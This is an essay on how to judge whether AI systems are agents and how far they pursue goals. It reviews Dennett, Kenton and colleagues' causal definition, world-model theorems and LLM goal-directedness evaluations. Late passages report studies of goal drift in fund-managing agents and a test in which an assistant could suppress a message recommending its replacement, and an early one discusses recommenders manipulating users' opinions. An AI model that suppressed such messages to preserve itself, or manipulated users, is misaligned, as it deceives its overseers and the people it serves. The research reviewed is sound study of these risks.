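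Predictions about advanced AI have the toy's problem on a larger scale. A system may be predictable from its apparent goals in every situation observed so far, but none of those situations involved human extinction. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online discussion of Dennett's idea, includes the objection that this record is a poor reason to trust the same method when it predicts that the system will cause human extinction. The objector would rather have evidence about the system's mechanism, what its training tends to produce, or trends in AI. This seems right, although the intentional stance can still suggest which dangerous behaviour to look for.

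Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (decision problems in which the system cannot see everything that matters), examine a machine's mechanism rather than comparing predictions. They ask whether its internal states can be read as beliefs without contradiction. In their worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as its degree of belief that a hidden condition holds. For this reading to work, the number must change after every input exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and the output must be the best action for that belief. In the example, one action is best below 0.1188 and the other is best from there upwards. The machine's model of the world may be quite wrong, as long as its updates and actions are consistent with that model.

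The clockwork toy's internal states might well fail a test like this even though its path is perfect. But the test requires complete knowledge of how the machine works, and Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian reasoning, which would exclude people. The problem of multiple readings also remains, since a machine can have more than one consistent interpretation.

### Whether the pattern is really there

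Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a reason to think agency is more than a way of talking, even if so much depends on the observer. He printed frames of 900 dots, ten rows of ninety, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to make a row of thick bars, and then added varying amounts of random noise. Listing every dot transmits any frame in 900 bits, but for most of the frames it is shorter to give the rule and then list the exceptions. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The bars would therefore be real even if creatures with different eyes never noticed them.

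The grid-world results fit this criterion. Listing the triangle's moves one by one scores ln 4, about 1.39, per step on the table's scale, where lower is better. For the 25 steps of running in circles, the list scores 34.7, the device description 18.01 and the agent description 37.48, so only the device description improves on the list. For the 100 random steps, the list scores 138.6, which is better than either description, so the 92% probability of a device came from comparing two descriptions that were both worse than the list. On the slow route to the blue balloon, the list scores 91.5 and both descriptions do better. By Dennett's standard, the reflexes and the goal are both real patterns in that path, and the goal is the more efficient of the two.

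Dennett made the same point about chess with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who knows the grid's one rule can predict every cell perfectly, but only by calculating a few trillion cells through several hundred thousand rounds. An observer who sees the pattern as a chess player can predict White's next move by working out the best one in her head. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may damage it. But her predictions are far better than chance, which they would not be if she were only imagining the chess. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns, but nobody has become rich by betting on those.

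This is a good answer to the charge that anything goes, though it concedes more than some readers expect. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman, Ella, in different ways. Their predictions mostly agree, and each treats his own failures as noise. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Jones may have predicted her behaviour just as well over the years. Dennett argues that there would then be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. Two good interpretations may therefore conflict for ever, although an interpretation can still be plainly wrong. One sign of this is that its defender needs ever stranger excuses for what she does. Other writers go further and make agency itself relative to a frame of reference, which Dennett's account of patterns does not require.

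The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language. He thought everyday predictions of behaviour work because they pick up the effects of these structures despite the noise. Dennett replied that order in behaviour can also come from many small processes shaped by selection, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without those principles being written anywhere in the bird. If Fodor was right, success at predicting a coding agent's behaviour from its goal is only a clue to what researchers should look for inside the model. Dennett would say that this success is already enough to count the system as an agent.

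## Judging agency by whether behaviour changes with its consequences

A clockwork toy can copy an agent's path to a balloon, but it will follow the same path after somebody moves the balloon. Kenton and colleagues used this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge something else if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

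To make the definition precise, Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. An intervention sets a variable from outside. Pushing a barometer's needle down does not cause rain, although a falling needle often precedes it, so interventions can distinguish causation from correlation. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which it depends on its causes. For the price a firm charges today, the mechanism is the firm's pricing rule. Researchers usually assume that mechanisms are independent. The physical law that relates air temperature to altitude, for instance, is the same in every country. An agent is an exception because its rule responds to changes in other mechanisms.

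### The mouse and the cheese

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

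0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives the remaining 0.30. An experimenter can change either mechanism (the ice or the placement of the cheese), and the best choice changes accordingly.

| Moves as intended | Cheese on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
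| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the experimenter moves the cheese and the mouse's rule changes from "go right" to "go left", the mouse passes. The third row is a harder test because the cheese is still on the right, but the ice now usually carries the mouse in the opposite direction, so it should set off to the left. A mouse that always headed for the square more likely to hold the cheese would pass in the second row and fail in the third.

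The mouse must also have a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine repeating the trial many times, with the change in place each time, until the mouse's behaviour settles. If the experimenter instead moved the cheese in a single trial after the behaviour had settled, the mouse would go the wrong way, but this would not be evidence against its agency.

### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

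The mouse example specifies in advance who is choosing and what it wants, whereas Kenton and colleagues' algorithms are meant to discover both. The first algorithm starts with a list of variables and their mechanisms. It holds everything fixed except two of them, varies one, and draws an arrow to the other if the other changes. In the mouse's case, it finds that the rule for choosing changes with how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is placed.

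Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what is only useful to it. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it went, but its rule still changed whenever the cheese moved, something other than the consequences of its choice would be driving the change. A second algorithm uses these results to label the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as the goal, and groups decisions and goals linked in this way into a single agent. A third works in the opposite direction, from a diagram of decisions and goals to the arrows that experiments should find.

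Kenton and colleagues proved that the first two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. The first two are that agents respond optimally to every change and that they never switch between equally good rules without a reason. The third is that only agents' decision rules adapt for the sake of their consequences. The fourth is that the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any variable, with the agents' knowledge. The fifth is that each agent's decisions affect its own goal and no two agents share a goal. If the fifth assumption fails, the algorithms can recover the wrong diagram. They treat a person and a robot assistant with a shared goal as one agent, and they miss an agent whose choice affects its reward only through someone else's decision.

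Nobody could run all these experiments on a person or a large AI system. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, wrote under a forum post by zac_kenton that the existence of practical algorithms is "almost irrelevant", because the main aim is to clarify concepts. One of the paper's examples supports him. Everitt and others had earlier proposed a recommendation system that is rewarded for the clicks a model of the user predicts, not for actual clicks, and argued that it would have no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the model came from. If engineers built it from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model and therefore the recommendations. Under the paper's definition, the system could then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

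### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent by this test. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known how the heater would work, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same applies to a policy that engineers train by reward and then freeze. The frozen policy generally fails the test because it will not adapt to a new environment, but the training process passes because it would have produced a different policy there. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

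Treating a device's creation process as part of the system explains why a thermostat seems to have a purpose even though it cannot adapt. But the same reasoning would make a hammer part of an agent, since its designers would have given it another shape if nails were different. The designers do all the adapting, so it is natural to call them the agents and the hammer their tool. Including the creation process is more useful when that process is automatic, as in reward training, because the policy may then have been shaped by a goal that no person intended.

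The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. With all three in the graph, the algorithms label the blueprint as a decision and correct readings as its goal. Removing only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, because its makers would have produced a different one for a different temperature scale. Removing only the readings makes the thermometer the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that decisions and goals are relative to the choice of variables. Orseau and colleagues' calculation similarly depended on a list of possible goals. An advantage of the causal test is that, once the variables are fixed, experiments determine the answer rather than prior probabilities.

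### Language models with fixed weights

A coding agent's weights do not change while it works, so the remark about frozen policies seems to exclude it. But Kenton and colleagues say the test is reliable with humans partly because it is easy to tell a person, in ordinary language, that the consequences of an action have changed, and it is just as easy to tell a language model. Suppose a programmer tells the coding agent that the command for running the software tests now erases the customer database, and the agent stops using that command. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss such a case, so any verdict on it is an inference from their definition.

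Whether the warning changed the agent's policy depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the complete rule that maps everything the model could read to what it would do, training fixed it, and the warning is one more input, like a temperature reading. If the policy is the rule for choosing commands in this job, the warning changed it. The second reading seems better. One could also describe a person as following a single fixed rule from a lifetime's experience to the next action, so on the first reading that person would never adapt to anything. The mouse's way of learning from its trials may also stay the same throughout, but Kenton and colleagues still count its rule as changing when it learns that the cheese has moved.

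*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives this reading some support. It describes agents as systems that would change their behaviour if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed, and it studies policies that take a description of the change as input and adapt without retraining. It does not say whether such a policy is an agent by the 2022 definition.

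A single sensible reaction to a changed consequence would be weak evidence of agency. A thermostat with a switch marked "heater reversed" can adapt to that one change because its designer foresaw it, and a language model may have been trained on many accounts of people avoiding a dangerous command. A better experiment would use unfamiliar changes and describe them without recommending a response. It would also include changes that don't affect the goal, which an agent should ignore.

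Sometimes the experimenter should let the agent discover the change without being told. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must work out which environment they are in. They proved that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent can do nearly as well as possible in both only if its memory differs between them. For example, the middle square looks the same to the mouse wherever the cheese tends to be, so a mouse with the same memory in both cases would go right equally often in both. Its chance of success would then be at most 0.50 in at least one case, when the best possible is 0.70. A language model's weights are the same in both cases, so the difference would have to be in its input or its saved notes. If so, the whole system adapts, including its memory, and a test of the model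 alone could miss this.

### What a system must know in order to adapt

Kenton and colleagues' definition requires behaviour to respond to consequences, but it does not specify what a system must have learned to respond well. Richens and Everitt proved that a system that performs well under enough changes must have learned a causal model of its world. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, an online explanation of their paper, gives the intuition that to control an outcome whatever happens, a system has to take account of the outcome's causes, the causes of those causes, and so on.

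The proof shows how to recover the model from the system's choices. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through a small case, retold here with a hidden lamp. An agent is rewarded for guessing correctly whether the lamp is on or off. When a certain switch is up, the lamp is off with a probability P that the experimenter does not know. The experimenter tells the agent that she will leave the lamp alone with probability q and otherwise turn it on. The lamp is then off with probability qP, so "off" is the better guess only if qP is more than one half. If the agent changes its guess at q = 5/7, P must be 0.7. If a similar experiment with the switch down gives a probability of 0.1, the experimenter can infer from the agent's guesses that the switch affects the lamp.

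Richens and Everitt's theorem covers much larger networks of causes. If an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of such interventions, its choices determine the whole causal graph behind its goal and all the probabilities. If it falls slightly short of the optimum, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough to work out a good policy for each change. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

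The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent must cope with changes to every variable in its environment, including some that it cannot observe.
- The best decision must depend on the environment, since otherwise one habit would work everywhere.
- The environment must not be one of a few finely tuned exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes how widely results vary but not their average.
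- The agent's decision must not affect its goal by changing the environment.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. This does not weaken the result, because an agent that doesn't need this information could ignore it. The last condition in the list is more serious, since it excludes the mouse, whose choice changes its position, and the coding agent, which edits files. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this condition. The algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's shorter paper still requires optimal choices and a known measure of success, and it does not recover the mechanisms of variables that the decision affects directly.

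### Many goals in one environment

A related series of papers on "world models" keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The term's meaning remains surprisingly ambiguous, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use it to mean an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and the action taken. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can observe every state and reach it from any other.

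Their method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the mouse has to return to the middle square and try to go right 100 times. With its first action, it must commit itself either to moving right at most r times or to moving right more than r times. As r increases, a good agent switches from the second goal to the first at around r = 75, which reveals that it moves as intended about 75% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the estimate P̂ of a true probability P is limited by

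|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the greatest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.20 when n is 11 and about 0.065 when n is 101. An agent that is competent at longer tasks must therefore have more accurate knowledge.

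Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on one-step goals gives no useful information about the probabilities. This fits the thermostat, which controls a room's temperature without predicting anything. The proof also corrects a common reading of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that a policy that always takes the same action could count as a "model" in the theorem's sense.

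Later papers relax the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose actions partly at random and cannot observe their whole environment. The agent must achieve more than half of the best possible chance of success, and the recovered model is less accurate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, which is closer to real systems that do some tasks well and fail at others. In an earlier simulation by Richens and colleagues, with 20 states and five actions, agents failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

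An agent's choices can reveal what tends to follow from each action, but Nayebi also proved that in general they do not reveal what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Theorems of this kind also cannot show that an agent represents a distinction that its tasks never test. Adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. If two features of a familiar environment always change together, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody changes one of them separately.

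These theorems bear on the disagreement between Dennett and Fodor because they show that sufficiently varied success guarantees something about what a system has learned. They do not establish that the system has the sentence-like internal representations Fodor argued for. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but note that the agent might not use it to plan. An impossibly large table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem.

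The theorems also require much more than Kenton and colleagues' test does. A mouse that adapts when the cheese moves has responded to one change, which is enough to make it an agent but shows little about how much of its world it understands. The same may be true of a coding agent. METR and OpenAI measure how often such agents finish their tasks, but applying the theorems requires knowing how close an agent comes to the best possible performance, either across many goals or as the consequences of its actions change.

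## Measuring how far language models pursue a goal

Measuring goal-directedness, meaning how far a system's behaviour is organised towards a particular outcome, requires an estimate of what the system could have done. A coding agent that stops with one test still failing may have been unable to fix the fault, or it may have given up too soon on a fault it could fix. The result looks the same, but only giving up too soon is evidence that the agent wasn't pursuing its goal. A very capable system can also succeed at an easy task with hardly any persistence.

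### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, made this estimate by testing models on the parts of a task as well as on the whole. They define a model's goal-directedness as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and a score of 0 means it did no better than random actions. A weak model can do a task badly and still score 1, as long as it does as well as its abilities allow.

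The tasks take place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model can measure each block any number of times, but the readings vary by about 10%. In one task, it must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In a separate test of ability, it only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that makes the same errors as the model made in this separate test and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is the result expected if the model uses its full ability. If towers of two random blocks average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers average 17 cm and the model's own towers average 16 cm, the model's score is 0.5.

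In the other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes it knew the heights and only had to name the best arrangement. In other versions it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. In the hardest version, it had to do all of this without being told the heights.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was just the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking any. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to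 "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below its full ability.

One possible explanation is that models get worse at everything as their input gets longer. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than they did on the whole task, so length was not the main cause. The models also ranked in much the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect a fairly stable trait.

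It is less certain that this trait is goal-directedness. Deciding when to stop measuring while keeping track of a larger plan is also an ability, and none of the separate tests measured it. A cook who can time any single dish may burn one when preparing three, without caring any less about the dinner. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which Everitt and colleagues point out could conflict with careful measurement. A low score shows that a model did not use abilities it had displayed elsewhere, but the reason could be weak goal-directedness, difficulty combining tasks, or training to be brief.

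### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the intentional stance, as Orseau and colleagues did, but they compare a goal with random choice instead of with a device. For a given goal, they consider every level of success that a system could achieve. At each level they take the policy that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the system's decisions and subtract the accuracy of a random guess:

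MEG = max E[ln π(d) − ln(1/k)], summed over all decisions

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". Here π(d) is the probability that the policy gives to the system's actual decision d, k is the number of options, and E is the average over the system's behaviour.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and chooses the side with the cheese 90% of the time. The best predictor also chooses that side with probability 0.9, so the gain over guessing is

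0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368

The score is measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time scores about 0.37 out of a possible 0.69. One that goes to it 80% of the time, the example MacDermott and colleagues use, scores 0.19, and one that does so 50% of the time scores zero. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because avoiding it so regularly is just as unlikely to be an accident. The score also depends on how demanding the goal is. In a simulated grid, the best possible policy scored lower as the target grew from one square to four, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

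This measure does not separate effort from ability. A mouse with a blocked nose that finds the right side 60% of the time scores only 0.02, however hard it tries. A thermostat that always switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm would score the full 0.69 for each decision, because the measure compares behaviour with random choice, not with a simple rule.

To apply the measure to a language model, the investigator has to name some outcome in the world, such as passing the software tests. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little, because any policy without randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards doing exactly what it does. If the investigator names the wrong outcome, a system that single-mindedly pursues a different one may get a low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore don't treat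 a low score as evidence that a system has no goal. They suggest that methods for examining a system's internal workings could eventually show which outcomes it pursues.

### Maps and plans inside a model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined both a model's behaviour and its internal workings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose weights OpenAI has published, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Its moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 78.7% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as heading for the top right.

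Arghal and colleagues then blocked the way with a locked door, so that the model had to fetch a key, and it reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, the model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in an identical grid without a key. They suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

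Removing the door resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because it changes what picking up the key achieves. The model picked up the key in every run where it was needed and in 17% of runs where it was not, so its behaviour responded to the change, though imperfectly. The 75% figure is less striking than it looks, because about 97% of the moves in that grid were optimal and some of the few errors would have gone towards the key by chance.

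Arghal and colleagues used probes, small separate networks that learn to predict some fact from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained one probe to identify the contents of each square from activations just before the model began to reason. On grids 11 squares wide, it correctly identified 75.7% of squares, compared with 39.1% for a simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations. The resulting map was imprecise and showed walls poorly, but even on the largest grids the predicted goal position was on average less than two squares from the true one.

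A map like this can help distinguish inability from lack of pursuit, because a system that is mistaken about where things are may make bad moves while still pursuing its goal. On average, 57.9% of the model's moves that were not optimal on the real grid were optimal on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from poor knowledge of the grid. The true share may be smaller than 57.9%, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid are often good, so some errors would fit a wrong map by chance. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the recovered map.

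Another probe tried to decode the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from activations afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, which is a weak baseline because paths through a grid often run straight for several squares. After reasoning, the map and the longer plans were harder to decode but the next move was easier, so the model may have been narrowing its focus to the immediate choice.

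Probes could read a map in the activations even if the model did not use it, so Arghal and colleagues tested whether the map affects the model's moves. They replaced some activations with those from a grid where the model's position or the goal was different. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, had no effect on the moves. The moves changed only when they replaced every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the description of the grid is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, so the experiment did not establish that the map guides the moves.

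### Which goal, and how much behaviour can reveal

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that there is an objective quantity to measure. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. Adding a condition can make each description more specific, and it is hard to say in general which one fits. An experimenter can test between any two of them, for instance by replacing the cheese with bread, but only after thinking of both. This is a good objection to claims about exactly what a system wants, but a weaker one to a score for a single stated goal, which can be informative even if the goal is vague. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such scores may be useful in suitable settings.

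They also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To interpret the move, the first mouse must work out what the other expects her to do. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters in practice because many AI agents now work in teams.

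Rajcic and Søgaard are equally sceptical of internal evidence. They argue that different systems may store the same goal in different ways, and that a mouse might be searching for cheese while representing only "something yellow". They criticise work such as *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, in which Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. The classifier learned to distinguish versions of the model trained with feedback on every token from versions trained with feedback on only a few. Xu and Rivera treated the second group as more goal-directed. In reply, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier given only the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned.

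That result shows how hard it is to compare the weights of different networks, but anyone could have discovered the task by running them. Arghal and colleagues read the activations of a single model as it worked, so the result does not undermine their maps. A more serious problem is that their probe looked for a square the researchers had labelled as the goal. A model told to avoid that square would also need information about its location. The map is therefore evidence of what information the model has, and only the model's moves indicate that it is trying to reach the square.

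Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that an agent's past behaviour does not always reveal what it will do when conditions change, even under generous assumptions. They assumed that the agent always chooses the best action according to its internal model of the world, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40% of patients with good blood pressure, B always works and A works half the time. Doctors then give every patient a drug that makes their blood pressure good. One internal model that fits all the observations predicts that B will now work for 80% of patients and A for 20%. Another fits them equally well but predicts 40% for B and 80% for A, so the AI's past behaviour does not reveal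 which treatment it will choose.

If the AI learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how, its past behaviour rules out none of its options. The same is true if its real goal is unknown, unless the observer can assume some connection between that goal and the one it has appeared to pursue. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities, which fits Richens and Everitt's theorem that an agent's choices reveal its whole causal model if it adapts well to enough different changes.

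Evidence from inside an AI could answer Bellot and colleagues better than it answers Rajcic and Søgaard. The medical AI's goal is uncertain because nobody can see its model of the world, so a probe that recovered that model would remove the uncertainty. The probe would have to remain accurate after the change, and experimenters would need to show that the AI acts on what the probe reads. But even a perfect reading of an AI's beliefs would not show whether its goal is this particular cheese or any cheese.

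### Tests on stronger models

Arghal and colleagues also tried hiding part of the grid. Even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. The researchers left these grids out of the main study because it was too hard to tell whether these mistakes came from inability or from a failure to pursue the goal.

Other researchers have tested whether models keep to a goal under pressure. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) warned that its test was too simple for comparing future models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already drifted very little. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. An agent manages a fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages urge it to favour companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet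 4.5 and the other newer models hardly drifted.

The results were worse when a newer model took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered. In a related test, some models put new money into profitable companies but did not sell the low-emission shares they had inherited. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when its instructions stated that the budget included shares it already held. A model that has misunderstood its instructions can therefore seem to have abandoned a goal or to be unable to pursue it.

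Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in a consistent direction, as a system pursuing the wrong goal would be expected to. They ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on each question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model reasoned or acted. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal steadily. Their results are evidence against a hidden goal in these tasks, but not against pursuit of the assigned goal, since a model can pursue a goal and still make inconsistent errors.

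In the largest of these experiments, *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had asked for, collecting over 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated settings. In one setting, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company stop using it. The researchers varied six features that should matter to a system acting strategically, such as a threat to replace it or whether its action would work, and six others, such as the date or the wording of its instructions. The two groups of features explained the behaviour about equally well. More capable models did not act more strategically overall, although they tended to be more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's.

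The equal split depends partly on how Järviniemi and colleagues sorted the features, which they describe as a judgement call. They counted an explicit instruction to avoid misaligned behaviour as non-strategic, but a system pursuing its user's goals should respond to that too. The four features with the largest effects were stated goals, conflicts over goals, instructions about misaligned behaviour and instructions about acting independently. The feature closest to Kenton and colleagues' test, whether the action would achieve its purpose, was not among them. Much of these models' behaviour therefore depended on the goals their instructions gave them, which leaves open whether any of those goals were the models' own.

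## Whether an agent needs reasons and goals of its own

Some philosophers would deny that a coding agent acts, even if it pursues a goal steadily, adapts when conditions change and is easy to predict. On the most widely accepted theory of action, acting requires reasons, and therefore beliefs and desires. Philosophers who start from biology ask whether a system makes and maintains itself, so that things can go well or badly for it. Other critics object that people choose an AI system's goals, which makes it their instrument.

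### Acting for reasons

In 1957 the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that an action is intentional if and only if the person doing it can say why, from her own point of view. A woman crossing a room to open a window can say that the room is stuffy. As Wong explains in *Interrogating artificial agency*, she need not have thought about this reason as she crossed, as long as it was available to her. If a doctor taps her knee and her leg kicks, the kick is not intentional, because she has no reason for it, even though she may know its cause.

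Donald Davidson argued that reasons are also causes. When a woman opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it will let some in, her desire and belief both make sense of her action and cause it. They must cause it in the right way, however. Suppose a waiter wants to drop a tray to embarrass his manager, and the thought makes him so nervous that his hands shake and the tray falls. His desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the tray intentionally.

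If a programmer asks a coding agent why it deleted a line, it will probably reply that the line added the tax a second time. That looks like an answer to Anscombe's question, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, including an edit it never made. Davidson's version is harder to satisfy because something inside the system must represent the line as adding the tax again, and this must have led to the edit. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the programmer has read a reason into the output that the agent never gave.

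Wong points out that philosophers developed these theories by studying healthy adults, whose status as agents nobody doubts, to determine which of an adult's movements are actions. For an AI system, the first question is whether it can act at all, and a theory designed to separate people's actions from their reflexes may set the wrong standard for answering it.

### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

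Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the problem into whether a language model represents the world and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They take five conditions for representation from several rival theories. The model's internal states must carry information about the world, affect its output, support sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and have arisen through some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five.

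One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without any description of the rules or the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves, although the game has far too many positions to memorise. Probes reading its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

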